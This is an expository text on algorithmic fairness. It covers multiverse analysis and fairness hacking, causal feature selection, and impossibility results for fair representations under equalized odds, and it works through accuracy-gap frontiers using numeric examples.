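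### 61,440 models from one survey

A developer makes many choices besides which features to use. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) compared the effects of nine of them with a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run a study in every plausible way and look at all the results. The models used data from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, to predict which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance.

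One choice was whether to drop race, sex, both or neither from the features. Others included the type of model, whether to sort age and income into bands, and whether to leave small racial groups out of the training data. The nine choices have 61,440 possible combinations, and Simson and his co-authors trained and tested a model for every one. They calculated the maximum gap for each pair of racial groups and took the largest.

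The results covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% and had only a weak correlation with the gap (0.19), so models of similar accuracy often had very different gaps. The next step was to estimate how much of the variation in the gap each choice explained:

| Choice | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| How to divide people between training and test data | 37.5% |
| That division combined with the cut-off | 31.3% |
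| The cut-off for predicting coverage | 8.1% |
| Dropping race or sex, combined with the division, cut-off and model type | 0.8% |
| Dropping race or sex, combined with the model type | 0.6% |

Dropping race or sex alone isn't among the ten largest effects, so it explains no more than about 0.5%. Whether the model used race hardly mattered here, probably because other features carry much of the same information.

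Simson and colleagues were surprised that the division of the data mattered most, but tiny groups are a likely explanation. The smallest racial group makes up 0.01% of the data, which would be three people in a test set of 30,000. If only one of them has coverage, the group's TPR can only be 0 or 1, and comparing all pairs of groups picks out extreme rates like these. Moving one person from the test data to the training data could then change the reported gap completely. Repeating the analysis with five random seeds gave very similar results, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the group is tiny however the data is divided.

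The low end of the range also needs some caution, because some of the models didn't correctly identify anyone with coverage, and a model that predicts "no coverage" for everybody has a gap of zero.

### One model, 28 scores

In a second study, Simson and colleagues left the models alone and changed only how they tested them. They varied three things:

- whether to compare every racial group separately or to merge all the minorities into one group;
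- whether to leave out of the test data the groups that the developer had left out of the training data;
- whether to test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens.

This gives 28 ways to score the same predictions. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model that didn't use race had a maximum gap of 0.638 in the standard test and 0 in another. A second model, which also didn't use race, went from 1 to 0.

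A developer can report a favorable number simply by running all 28 tests and publishing the lowest result. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking", after "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. It is hard to spot because each test can sound reasonable on its own. A developer might say that only data from San Francisco were available, or that the smallest groups were too small to give reliable rates.

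Merging groups can hide a gap. Suppose the TPR is 0.8 for the majority, 1 for one minority and 0.6 for another, and the two minorities have the same number of qualified people. Merging the minorities gives them a TPR of 0.8, the same as the majority's, even though the two differ by 0.4.

The highest of the 28 scores isn't necessarily the most accurate, though. Comparing groups separately can produce a gap near 1 from a handful of people, and a developer who merges small groups for that reason may be acting in good faith. Small groups probably explain part of the very large spread the study found.

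Simson and his co-authors propose publishing the gap under every evaluation strategy, so that readers can see where the developer's preferred number falls. This takes little computation for a finished model, because nobody has to retrain it. Repeating the analysis for every combination of design choices takes a lot of computation, but a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the important choices. The effects estimated from that sample had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full analysis, although the ranking of the minor effects was much less reliable. They also warn against using the analysis to search for the model or test with the smallest gap.

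The weak point is the list of choices, because a developer who wants to hide a gap can omit whatever test would reveal it. The authors acknowledge that the method depends on someone identifying the relevant decisions carefully, and they suggest that stakeholders could request such an analysis. The safeguard would be better if those stakeholders also wrote the list.

### Selecting features with independence tests

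Some researchers have tried to automate the choice of features. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider a developer who can add features from many sources and wants to add only those that won't make the data less fair. The developer first lists "admissible" features, through which the group may influence decisions, much like Dutta and colleagues' critical features. The algorithm then sorts the remaining candidates:

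1. Test whether each candidate is independent of the group, either on its own or among people with the same values of some of the admissible features. Keep it if so, because it adds no information about the group beyond what the developer already allows.
2. For each candidate that failed, test whether it is independent of the outcome, given the admissible features and those kept in step 1. Keep it if so. It does carry information about the group, but an optimal classifier has no reason to use it.
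3. Reject everything else.

A faster version tests many candidate features together. If they pass as a set, it keeps them all. Otherwise, it splits the set in half at random and tests each half. On a German credit dataset, this reduced the number of tests from 525 to 81. With 1,000 simulated people and 1,000 features, the faster version wrongly dropped fewer than five harmless features, compared with about 47 for the one-by-one version.

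The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. The classifier must be optimal, because otherwise it may still use the features from step 2. The outcome must not influence any of the features. The data must also be "faithful" to the causes behind them, which means that two variables never look independent merely because their connections cancel out.

The eight applicants show what can go wrong without faithfulness. Features 1 and 2a are each independent of the group, so both pass step 1, but together they reveal the group exactly and allow a gap of 1. The faster version would also keep both, because although the pair fails when tested together, each feature passes once the pair is split.

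Galhotra and colleagues tested the algorithm with logistic regression on medical, credit, income and COMPAS data. Using all the features gave the highest accuracy and the largest differences in error rates. Using only the admissible features gave small differences but much lower accuracy. On the medical and credit data, the algorithm kept the differences small and lost little accuracy.

A substantial difference remained on the COMPAS data. The admissible features there were age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge, and the algorithm never removes an admissible feature. Dressel and Farid's smaller model used only age and prior convictions and had a gap of 0.22, so choosing among the other features could not be relied on to close the gap.

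The algorithm also tests for a different property than equalized odds requires. Step 1 looks for features that are independent of the group, while a worst-case gap of zero requires features that are independent of the group *given the outcome*. Suppose the developer of the running example has no admissible features and finds one that 35 people in each group have, so it passes step 1. All 35 are qualified in A, but only 20 are in D. Accepting the people with this feature gives A a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0, and D a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.19. The gap is 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the original classifier. The new rule makes 30 errors instead of 52 and accepts equally many people from both groups, so it is more accurate and satisfies demographic parity, but it is further from equalized odds.

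### Is it better than just dropping the protected attribute?

*Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts this kind of selection to features that arrive one at a time, as when a bank keeps creating new indicators of fraud. The algorithm keeps features that predict the outcome and drops any connected to the protected attribute. To make up for the lost information, it brings back features it had set aside as redundant, provided they have no such connection. The stated aim is to minimize errors while keeping the maximum gap below a limit, but the algorithm selects features using independence tests and doesn't check the gap.

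They compared it with using all the features and with dropping only the protected attribute, on five standard datasets about income, credit and crime. The table gives averages over five runs of a logistic regression, with accuracy first and the maximum gap second:

| Dataset | All features | Protected attribute dropped | Algorithm | Features the algorithm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.849, 0.115 | 0.848, 0.095 | 0.805, 0.035 | 5 of 14 |
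| 2 | 0.679, 0.246 | 0.680, 0.236 | 0.550, 0.087 | 1 of 12 |
| 3 | 0.770, 0.287 | 0.736, 0.087 | 0.725, 0.061 | 8 of 25 |
| 4 | 0.806, 0.044 | 0.806, 0.026 | 0.804, 0.028 | 10 of 24 |
| 5 | 0.856, 0.421 | 0.855, 0.311 | 0.858, 0.307 | 14 of 123 |

Dropping the protected attribute narrowed the gap in all five datasets, by between 0.01 and 0.20, and accuracy fell noticeably only on dataset 3. These results are better than expected from the multiverse analysis. However, dropping the attribute can have little effect when the other features carry the same information, as in dataset 2.

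Zhang and colleagues report that their algorithm more than halves the average gap of the model with all features, from 0.22 to 0.10, and describe accuracy as virtually unchanged. The algorithm improves much less on dropping only the protected attribute. In datasets 3 to 5, the gaps from these two methods differ by less than the variation between runs. The algorithm clearly narrows the gap further only in datasets 1 and 2, where it lowers accuracy by 4 and 13 percentage points. In dataset 2 it keeps a single feature and is right 55% of the time, little better than chance, so the small gap there means little.

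### Language models

These studies use logistic regressions, random forests and similar methods that learn only from the table they receive. If a developer drops a column, such a model can recover the information only from the other columns. A language model used as a classifier also uses associations from its training text, for example between occupations and sex, so results from the older methods may not carry over. In the 2026 audit of language models mentioned in the previous section, extra features sometimes increased the disparities, which is early evidence that the effect of adding features is no easier to predict for language models.

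## Cleaned datasets for reuse: why one representation cannot guarantee equalized odds for two tasks

A regulator or data owner could transform the whole dataset before anyone uses it, instead of choosing which features to release. The transformed data, called a *representation*, would replace the original features. Ideally, every classifier built on it would satisfy equalized odds, so the worst-case gap would be zero for every task. A representation can guarantee a zero gap for one task in one population, but Lechner and colleagues proved that a useful one generally can't keep this guarantee when the applicants or the task change.

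### Cleaning the data once for everyone

In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues developed the proposal from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, transforms the data, and vendors then use it to build classifiers for their own purposes. They write that the transformed data can be used "to turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

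Their method replaces each person's record with a list of probabilities, one for each of a small number of *prototypes*, or typical people. The closer someone's record is to a prototype, the higher the probability. Training places the prototypes so as to balance three aims:

- The average probabilities should be the same in both groups.
- The prototypes should allow a good reconstruction of the original record.
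- They should also predict a chosen outcome accurately.

To test whether a representation could be reused, they trained one on census records to predict income while hiding sex, then used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the original records, and the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was more than 97% smaller.

The equal averages are a form of demographic parity, not equalized odds, and demographic parity limits accuracy when base rates differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2020) cites a theorem about representations that contain no information about the group. For any classifier built on one, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates. That difference is 0.3 for the 200 applicants, so at least one group would have an error rate of 15% or more. Equalized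 odds does not force these errors, because a perfect classifier satisfies it.

### The training game

Madras and colleagues extended the approach to equalized odds in 2018. They imagine a data owner who sells a representation to vendors. Some vendors care only about accuracy, while others want to discriminate. The owner trains up to four neural networks together:

- The **encoder** turns each record into a list of numbers, which is the representation.
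- The **classifier** predicts the outcome from the representation, as an accuracy-driven vendor would.
- The **decoder** reconstructs the original record from the representation and the group.
- The **adversary** guesses the group from the representation, as a malicious vendor might.

Training alternates between two steps. In one, the adversary stays fixed while the other networks change to reduce

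α × prediction error + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversary's score.

In the other, those networks stay fixed while the adversary changes to raise its score. The three weights set the balance between keeping useful information and hiding the group. After many rounds, the owner keeps the encoder and discards the rest.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives each person's outcome. Its score among the qualified is the share of A it guesses correctly plus the share of D it guesses correctly, minus 1. Its score among the unqualified is calculated the same way. The total is the sum of the two scores, which is 0 for random guessing and 2 for perfect guessing.

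An adversary that isn't given the outcome can penalize a representation even when its worst-case equalized-odds gap is zero. Suppose the representation records only whether each of the 200 applicants is qualified, which makes that gap zero. An adversary without the outcome could still guess A for every qualified applicant and D for everyone else, and would be right for 50% of A and 80% of D. Training would then push the encoder to blur whether applicants are qualified, which is the information a lender needs most. An adversary given the outcome gets no further information from this representation and scores 0.

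An adversary that isn't given the outcome can also miss a real problem. The previous section described a feature that 35 people in each group have. In group A all 35 are qualified, but in group D only 20 are. Because the feature is equally common in both groups, this adversary can't do better than chance. Given the outcome, it can score 0.49, which is twice the gap of 0.24 that the feature allows.

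### Why the best adversary's score limits the gap

Madras and colleagues prove that, for any classifier built on the representation, the sum of the TPR and FPR differences is at most the best possible adversary's score. The half-sum gap is therefore at most half that score.

The proof turns a classifier into an adversary that guesses each person's group. The original classifier for the 200 applicants accepts 80% of A's qualified people and 60% of D's, so among the qualified, the adversary guesses A for anyone accepted and D for anyone rejected. It guesses correctly for 80% of A and 40% of D, which contributes 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. Among the unqualified, the classifier accepts D more often, so the adversary reverses its guesses. It guesses correctly for 80% of A and 30% of D, which adds 0.1.

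The total of 0.3 is exactly the classifier's plain sum. The same construction works for any classifier, and the best adversary scores at least as high as each adversary built this way. (As the eight applicants showed, the limit can be up to twice the true worst-case gap.)

### When the adversary is too weak

The limit holds only for the best possible adversary. The owner needs an upper bound on that adversary's score, but a trained adversary gives only a lower bound. If the trained one scores 0.1, the best one scores at least 0.1 and could score higher. Madras and colleagues warn that a weak adversary leads the owner to underestimate what a malicious vendor could do.

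Features 1 and 2a from the eight applicants show how large the mistake can be. Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression, which can't compare the two features. Training sets both weights to zero, so the adversary guesses at random and scores 0. A lender who compares the two features can still produce a gap of 1.

Even a flexible adversary can fail if it is trained for the wrong goal. Here is an example from the same paper, scaled to 1,000 people. There are 950 people in A and 50 in D, and the representation is a single yes-or-no value:

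| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Value 0 | 920 | 30 |
| Value 1 | 30 | 20 |

An adversary trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, assigns A a higher probability than D at both values. If it must predict one group, it always predicts A, which is correct 95% of the time but reveals no difference between the groups. Predicting D for everyone with a 1 and A for everyone else is correct for about 97% of A and 40% of D, for a score of 0.37. Madras and colleagues therefore average the adversary's errors within each group before adding the averages, so that a small group counts as much as a large one.

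Zhao and colleagues keep cross-entropy but weight it to correct for such imbalances. They also train two adversaries, one on people with outcome 1 and one on people with outcome 0. On census income data, their method reduced the maximum gap more than Madras and colleagues' method did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to both the stronger adversaries and the loss.

The owner can also limit the mutual information between the representation and the group, which measures how much the representation reveals about the group. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* shows that this limits how far any decision rule using the representation can depart from demographic parity. The owner then relies on an estimate of the mutual information instead of a trained adversary.

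### Ten predictions from one representation

Madras and colleagues also tested whether a representation trained for one outcome makes predictions of other outcomes fairer. They used insurance and hospital records of more than 60,000 patients, grouped by whether they were older or younger than 70. They gave the adversary the Charlson index, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in the next few years, as the outcome. They kept the decoder so that the representation would retain information about other outcomes.

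They then froze the encoder and trained new classifiers, with no fairness constraint, to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for each of ten medical conditions. The table gives the average half-sum gap over the ten conditions, converted from their plain sums:

| What the new classifiers used | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original records | 0.130 |
| Representation from an ordinary network | 0.122 |
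| Representation from a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.116 |
| Representation trained against an adversary that saw only predictions and outcomes | 0.124 |
| Representation trained against an adversary that saw the representation and outcomes | 0.079 |

The full method lowered the average gap by about 40% compared with the original records. (The figure in the paper's text is about 20%, which doesn't match its results for the ten conditions.) It had the smallest gap of the five on seven of the ten conditions, and it lost only slightly more accuracy than the other representations. Making the original network's *predictions* fair helped much less, so the adversary seems to need access to the representation itself.

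These results are encouraging but fall well short of a guarantee. The gap was still 0.22 for one condition, compared with 0.255 using the original records. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the outcome given to the adversary, which here was the Charlson index. The experiment also used only vendors who aim for accuracy, and a malicious vendor might have produced larger gaps from the same representation.

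### A change in who applies

Even for a single task, a guarantee applies to a particular population. Feature 1 of the eight applicants, which splits each group's qualified and unqualified people in half, has a worst-case gap of zero. Suppose that next year only four of the eight apply:

| Person | Group | Qualified | Feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | A | Yes | 1 |
| x4 | D | Yes | 0 |
| x5 | A | No | 1 |
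| x8 | D | No | 0 |

Each person's qualifications and data are the same as before, but a lender who accepts everyone with a 1 now accepts all of A and none of D, so the gap is 1. Even if people from A with a 1 and people from D with a 0 are only twice as likely to apply as the others, both the TPR and the FPR of this lender are 2/3 in A and 1/3 in D, so the gap is 1/3.

Lechner and Ben-David prove that this problem is general. Take any task and any representation that allows at least one classifier other than the perfect one, its exact opposite and the two constant ones. There is then some population of applicants for which the worst-case gap is at least 0.5. (For demographic parity, the disparity can exceed 0.9 on any representation that isn't the same for everybody.)

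The proof relies on finding two people with the same outcome whom the classifier treats differently. Suppose both are qualified, but the one from A is accepted and the one from D is rejected. In a population of only people like these two, the TPR is 1 in A and 0 in D, so the half-sum gap is at least 0.5. If all such people belong to one group, the population combines some of them with people from the other group who have the opposite outcome. That case depends on the convention that an error rate is zero when a group has nobody with the relevant outcome.

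The excluded case is a representation that encodes only whether someone is qualified. Every classifier that uses it has a zero gap in any population, but a data owner who could produce it would already have solved the prediction problem.

Some changes in the population are harmless. Lechner and Ben-David describe a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. The difference in group sizes alone wouldn't matter, because demographic parity and equalized odds both compare rates calculated within each group. Parikh and colleagues showed that a worst-case gap of zero also stays zero when only the base rates change. The guarantee fails when the change affects *which* qualified or unqualified people apply differently in the two groups. This could easily happen if, for example, two employers with similar vacancies advertise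 in different places.

The theorem describes the worst possible selection of applicants, which Lechner and Ben-David concede is unlikely in practice. They argue that most real changes will still have some effect, which seems right, but the theorem doesn't quantify it.

### Two jobs and twenty people

Even if the applicants stay the same, a guarantee for one task may not hold for another. Suppose there are ten people in each group. Six in A and four in D qualify for job 1. Half of those people, and nobody else, also qualify for job 2:

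| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify for both jobs | 3 | 2 |
| Qualify for job 1 only | 3 | 2 |
| Qualify for neither | 4 | 6 |

A data owner releases a representation that records only which row each person is in. An employer can use it to make perfect decisions about either job. Call the perfect classifier for job 1 "job 1's rule", and likewise for job 2. Each rule can also be judged on the other job:

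| Rule | Judged on | TPR, A | TPR, D | FPR, A | FPR, D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1's | Job 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job 2's | Job 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job 2's | Job 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job 1's | Job 2 | 1 | 1 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 0.09 |

For job 1, the worst-case gap is zero because, in both groups, the qualified people are split evenly between the same two rows and all the unqualified people are in the third. A regulator who tested the representation on job 1 would therefore approve it.

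Three of the seven people in A who are unqualified for job 2 are qualified for job 1, compared with two of the eight in D. An employer who uses job 1's standard to fill job 2 therefore accepts unqualified people from A at a higher rate than from D. The gap is ½ × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.09, which is also the worst-case gap for job 2.

The data owner could reduce the worst-case gap to zero for both jobs by merging "job 1 only" with "neither", but an employer filling job 1 would then get at least 5 of the 20 decisions wrong.

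### Why no representation works for both

Lechner and Ben-David prove that, for any two different tasks in the same population, if the groups' base rates differ in at least one task, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee a zero equalized-odds gap on both.

To see why, suppose a representation did all of this for two jobs. Since it allows perfect accuracy, an employer can use it to apply either job's rule. Since every classifier on it must have a zero gap on both jobs, each job's rule must have a zero gap when judged on the *other* job. Each group can be divided into people who qualify for both jobs, for job 1 only, for job 2 only, and for neither.

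1. Judged on job 1, the TPR of job 2's rule is both / (both + job 1 only). This must be the same in A and D, so the ratio of "job 1 only" to "both" must be the same too.
2. Judged on job 2, the TPR of job 1's rule is both / (both + job 2 only). The ratio of "job 2 only" to "both" must therefore also match.
3. Judged on job 1, the FPR of job 2's rule is job 2 only / (job 2 only + neither), so the ratio of "neither" to "job 2 only" must match as well.

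Together, these ratios fix the shares of all four kinds of people, so the shares must be the same in A and D. Each job's base rate must then be the same in A and D, which contradicts the assumption.

If nobody qualifies for job 2 only, as in the example, step 3 doesn't determine a ratio. We can instead use the FPR of job 1's rule judged on job 2, which is job 1 only / (job 1 only + neither). This FPR is equal across groups only if the ratio of "neither" to "job 1 only" is also equal. In the example, that ratio is 4 to 3 in A and 6 to 2 in D, so the guarantee fails.

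There are two exceptions. If the tasks are identical, the same rule is perfect for both, so the gap is zero. If they are opposites, so that everyone qualifies for exactly one job, the perfect rule for one job is wrong about everyone for the other. Its TPR on that other job is 0 and its FPR is 1 in both groups, so the gap is again zero. The 2021 version of the theorem mistakenly includes opposite tasks, and the 2022 version excludes them.

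(The result also follows from the conflict between calibration and error rates in the COMPAS debate. The TPR of job 2's rule judged on job 1 is the precision of job 1's rule judged on job 2, so the guarantee would require equal precision as well as equal error rates.)

The conflict can arise even when base rates are equal. Suppose five of the ten people in each group qualify for each job. In A, the same five people qualify for both jobs, while in D, each person qualifies for exactly one. If job 1's rule is applied to job 2, it is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in D, so the gap is 1.

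However, the theorem rules out only a gap of exactly zero. In the first example, if all but one of the people in each group who qualify for job 1 also qualified for job 2, the worst-case gap would be about 0.04 for job 1 and 0.03 for job 2. A regulator who accepts a gap of 0.05 might therefore be able to approve one dataset for several closely related tasks. Lechner and Ben-David leave open how the gap depends on the similarity of the tasks.

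The theorem also concerns what a malicious employer *could* do. An employer who wants accurate decisions would use the perfect rule for each job and have no equalized-odds gap on either. So the result rules out a guarantee that holds whatever a vendor's aims are, but it doesn't show that vendors who seek accuracy would discriminate.

### One task, known in advance

Lechner and Ben-David accept that a guarantee is possible for one known task in one known population. They ask anyone who claims to offer a fair representation to specify the tasks and populations it covers.

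Zhao and colleagues describe a method for this case called conditional alignment. It trains the representation to be independent of the group given the outcome, which is the condition for a worst-case gap of zero described in the section on the eight applicants. The method needs people's groups only during training, whereas the correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed needs them when someone uses the classifier.

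They also wanted the overall error rates of the two groups to be similar, which equalized odds doesn't ensure. When the gap is zero,

difference in overall error rates = difference in base rates × |FPR − FNR|.

For the first section's example of equal TPRs and FPRs but unequal accuracy, this gives 0.3 × |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.09. Their method therefore trains the classifier to minimize the sum of the FPR and FNR, because if both are small, so is the difference between them.

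On the census income data, the other methods left a difference of about 0.12 between men's and women's error rates. Zhao and colleagues' method brought the difference close to zero at its strongest setting, but made more errors overall. Only a quarter of the people in these data had high incomes, and the method gives errors about them as much total weight as errors about everyone else. On the COMPAS data, where nearly half of the defendants reoffended, the method lost less accuracy than the other fair representations.

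Later work also tends to fix the task in advance. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) looks for the representation that keeps the most information about one task, subject to exact equalized odds and a limit on how much of the original data it retains. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) considers a data distributor who doesn't know which models people will train on the released data. It proves that users who choose different models will have similar levels of risk, under assumptions about those models. This makes the data reusable across models, a more modest goal than reuse across tasks.

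Kenfack and colleagues tried to avoid fitting a new representation each time by using the internal representations of a model for tabular data that they had already trained to be fair. They predicted income in Alabama, with sex, race and age as the protected attribute in turn, and trained three kinds of classifiers on each representation. The results were competitive with those of older methods that have to be fitted to the data. But they only predicted income, so the experiment doesn't test whether the representations stay fair when used to predict a different outcome.

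### When hiding the group can improve accuracy

The impossibility results are about guarantees. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask instead whether hiding the group can make predictions more accurate. This matters in medicine, where closing a gap by making diagnoses worse would harm patients.

Their answer is no if future patients come from the same population as the training data. A well-trained ordinary model keeps only information that helps to predict the recorded outcome. If hiding the group removes any of this information, it removes something that was useful in training and would still be useful for new patients from the same population. If it removes nothing, it has no effect. (A model with too little training data could be an exception, because it may pick up useless information about the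 group.)

Hiding the group can help if the link between group and outcome is an artifact of the training data and disappears later. Suppose a hospital's training images of sick women are blurrier than those of sick men. A model might learn to treat the two sexes differently, which would be a mistake at a hospital where the images are equally sharp for both.

To test this, Jones and colleagues trained models 660 times on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. Depending on the collection, the groups were based on sex, age, race or skin type. When the training and test data came from the same population, hiding the group never clearly improved accuracy for either group and often reduced it.

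They then altered the training data for half of the sick patients in one group and tested the models on unaltered data:

| Change to the training data | Effect of hiding the group |
|---|---|
| Blurred the images | More accurate for the affected group, if the images clearly reveal the group |
| Removed the patients | Little benefit |
| Labeled the patients healthy | Little benefit |

The effect of hiding the group depended strongly on how easily a model could detect it from the images. When the group was hard to detect, hiding it made predictions substantially worse for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that in such images, the features that reveal the group are hard to separate from those that reveal the disease, so removing the former damages the latter.

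Their proof applies to representations that hide group membership completely, as demographic parity requires. It doesn't carry over directly to equalized odds, because a representation that recorded only the true diagnosis would satisfy equalized odds without losing anything useful. But they repeated the experiments with Zhao and colleagues' conditional method and found the same trends. They measured accuracy within each group but not the equalized odds gap, so the experiments don't show whether either method brought the groups' error rates closer together.

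A change in the population can therefore undo a guarantee of equalized odds, but it can also make hiding the group worthwhile. To predict which will happen, a hospital would need to know what kind of bias its training data contain. Jones and colleagues knew this because they introduced the bias themselves. In practice, checking whether a representation helps requires test data without the bias, and a hospital with such data could train its model on them instead.

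## Census income data: how accuracy falls as the permitted gap shrinks

A developer who can't guarantee a zero gap for every use of the data can still limit the gap for a single classifier, say to 0.05, and look for the most accurate one within that limit. The **accuracy-gap frontier** is the curve of the highest accuracy attainable at each permitted gap. Researchers often measure it on US census data, typically by predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. They report that shrinking the gap lowers accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 13 percentage points.

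Most of these studies use the maximum gap, the larger of the TPR and FPR differences, so "gap" below means this maximum unless stated otherwise.

### The frontier for 200 applicants

Suppose the lender in the running example has only the original label and the group of each applicant, and may use random draws. The permitted gap limits how far apart the two groups' TPRs may be, and likewise their FPRs. These are the classifiers with the fewest errors:

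| Permitted gap | Group A | Group D | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept 70% of the "yes" labels and 20% of the "no" labels | Keep every decision | 67 | 66.5% |
| 0.12 | Accept 90% of the "yes" labels | Keep every decision | 55 | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | Keep every decision | Keep every decision | 52 | 74% |
| 0.8 | Keep every decision | Reject everyone | 40 | 80% |

The most accurate classifier rejects all of D because only 12 of the 36 people in D with a "yes" are qualified.

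The frontier is a straight line between these points because the lender can choose at random between two neighboring classifiers. With a permitted gap of 0.5, for example, the lender keeps A's decisions, accepts half of D's "yes" labels and makes 46 errors.

Accuracy rises fastest as the permitted gap first increases from zero. Each additional 0.01 of gap prevents one error up to a gap of 0.12, 0.375 errors between 0.12 and 0.2, and 0.2 errors after that. At a gap of zero, the lender rejects some people in A labeled "yes" and accepts some labeled "no", and a slightly larger gap lets it undo a little of both. By 0.12, it has stopped accepting people in A labeled "no". The only change left to undo in A is the rejection of one in ten people labeled "yes", and some of those people are unqualified anyway.

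Every frontier has this shape if the lender may use random draws. Randomly choosing between two classifiers always gives a point on the line between them or better, so the curve can't fall below that line. A lender who insists on a gap of exactly zero therefore loses accuracy at the highest rate on the curve during the last part of the reduction.

Equal opportunity has its own frontier, which starts at 59.5 errors instead of 67. In this example, equalized odds produces more errors than equal opportunity only when the permitted gap is below 0.12. From 0.12 on, the two curves are identical because the classifier that meets equal opportunity already keeps the FPR difference within the limit.

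### Putting a price on the gap

There is a general way to find points on the frontier. Instead of setting a limit, the lender minimizes

errors + penalty × gap

and varies the penalty. At a penalty of 30 errors per unit of gap, the four classifiers in the table score 67, 58.6, 58 and 64, so the lender keeps the original decisions. Below 20 it would reject all of D, between 37.5 and 100 it would choose the classifier with a gap of 0.12, and above 100 it would choose a gap of zero. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that problems with several groups also reduce to this form, with one penalty for each group's constraint.

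For equal opportunity, the solution is a separate cut-off for each group on the probability of outcome 1. To see why, consider one applicant from A with probability η of being qualified. Accepting this person instead of rejecting them reduces the expected number of errors by η − (1 − η), or 2η − 1. It also raises A's expected TPR in proportion to η. If A already has the higher TPR, that widens the difference, so the lender should accept only if

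2η − 1 ≥ λη / π_A,

where λ is the penalty and π_A is the share of *all* applicants who are qualified and in A. For D the sign of the penalty is reversed, because accepting someone from D narrows the difference. Solving for η gives

cut-off for A = 1 / (2 − λ/π_A),

cut-off for D = 1 / (2 + λ/π_D).

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. Without a penalty, both cut-offs are ½. As the penalty grows, A's cut-off rises and D's falls.

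The formula reproduces the frontier above, with π_A = 0.25 and π_D = 0.1. When λ reaches 0.1, D's cut-off falls to 1/3, the share of people labelled "yes" in D who are qualified, so the lender starts accepting them. When λ reaches 0.1875, A's cut-off rises to 0.8, the share of people labelled "yes" in A who are qualified, so the lender starts rejecting some of them. For 200 people, these values of λ correspond to penalties of 20 and 37.5 errors, the two values at which the lender switched classifiers.

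At λ = 0.1875, everyone in A with a "yes" is exactly at the cut-off, so the lender has to choose among them at random. A real score takes so many values that hardly anyone is exactly at a cut-off, so equal opportunity needs almost no random draws.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended this kind of result to the whole frontier and to many other fairness measures. They prove it by swapping decisions within a group. Suppose a lender accepts seven people with a 50% chance of repaying and rejects five with a 70% chance. On average, 3.5 of the people it accepts would repay. If it accepts the five and rejects the seven instead, that number is still 3.5, so the TPR doesn't change, but the expected number of errors falls from 7 to 5. The lender can keep making such swaps until it has a single cut-off for the group.

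(The cut-off can also be an upper one, so that people with *lower* probabilities get the positive decision. This can happen when the fairness measure counts harm as well as benefit, as with a treatment that helps sick patients and injures healthy ones. It doesn't happen when the measure is simply the TPR.)

### Why equalized odds needs two penalties

The swap also lowers the number of defaulters who get a loan, from 3.5 to 1.5. This is welcome under equal opportunity but may be forbidden under equalized odds, because if A's FPR is already lower than D's, lowering it further widens the gap. Wilms and Heitz acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover criteria that constrain two rates at once.

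Equalized odds therefore needs one penalty for the TPR difference, λ₁, and another for the FPR difference, λ₀. In the running example A has the higher TPR and D has the higher FPR. Accepting someone from A widens the first difference but narrows the second, so the lender accepts if

2η − 1 ≥ λ₁η / π_A − λ₀(1 − η) / ν_A,

where ν_A is the share of all applicants who are unqualified and in A, also 0.25. This normally still gives one cut-off per group. But the penalties that bring the gap to zero here are λ₁ = λ₀ = 0.25, and with those the right-hand side becomes η − (1 − η), which equals the left-hand side for *every* η. Everyone in A is tied, whatever their chance of being qualified. The penalties no longer say whom to accept, and the lender needs random draws to give A the required TPR and FPR.

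The same thing happens whenever equalized odds puts a group below its own ROC curve, as it did to the better-predicted groups in the credit study. Permitting a small gap can make the random draws unnecessary. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a permitted gap of 0.05 puts every group back on the edge of the region its score can reach, with no randomization. But the score for the 200 applicants has only two values, so even with a permitted gap of 0.12, the lender rejects one "yes" in ten at random.

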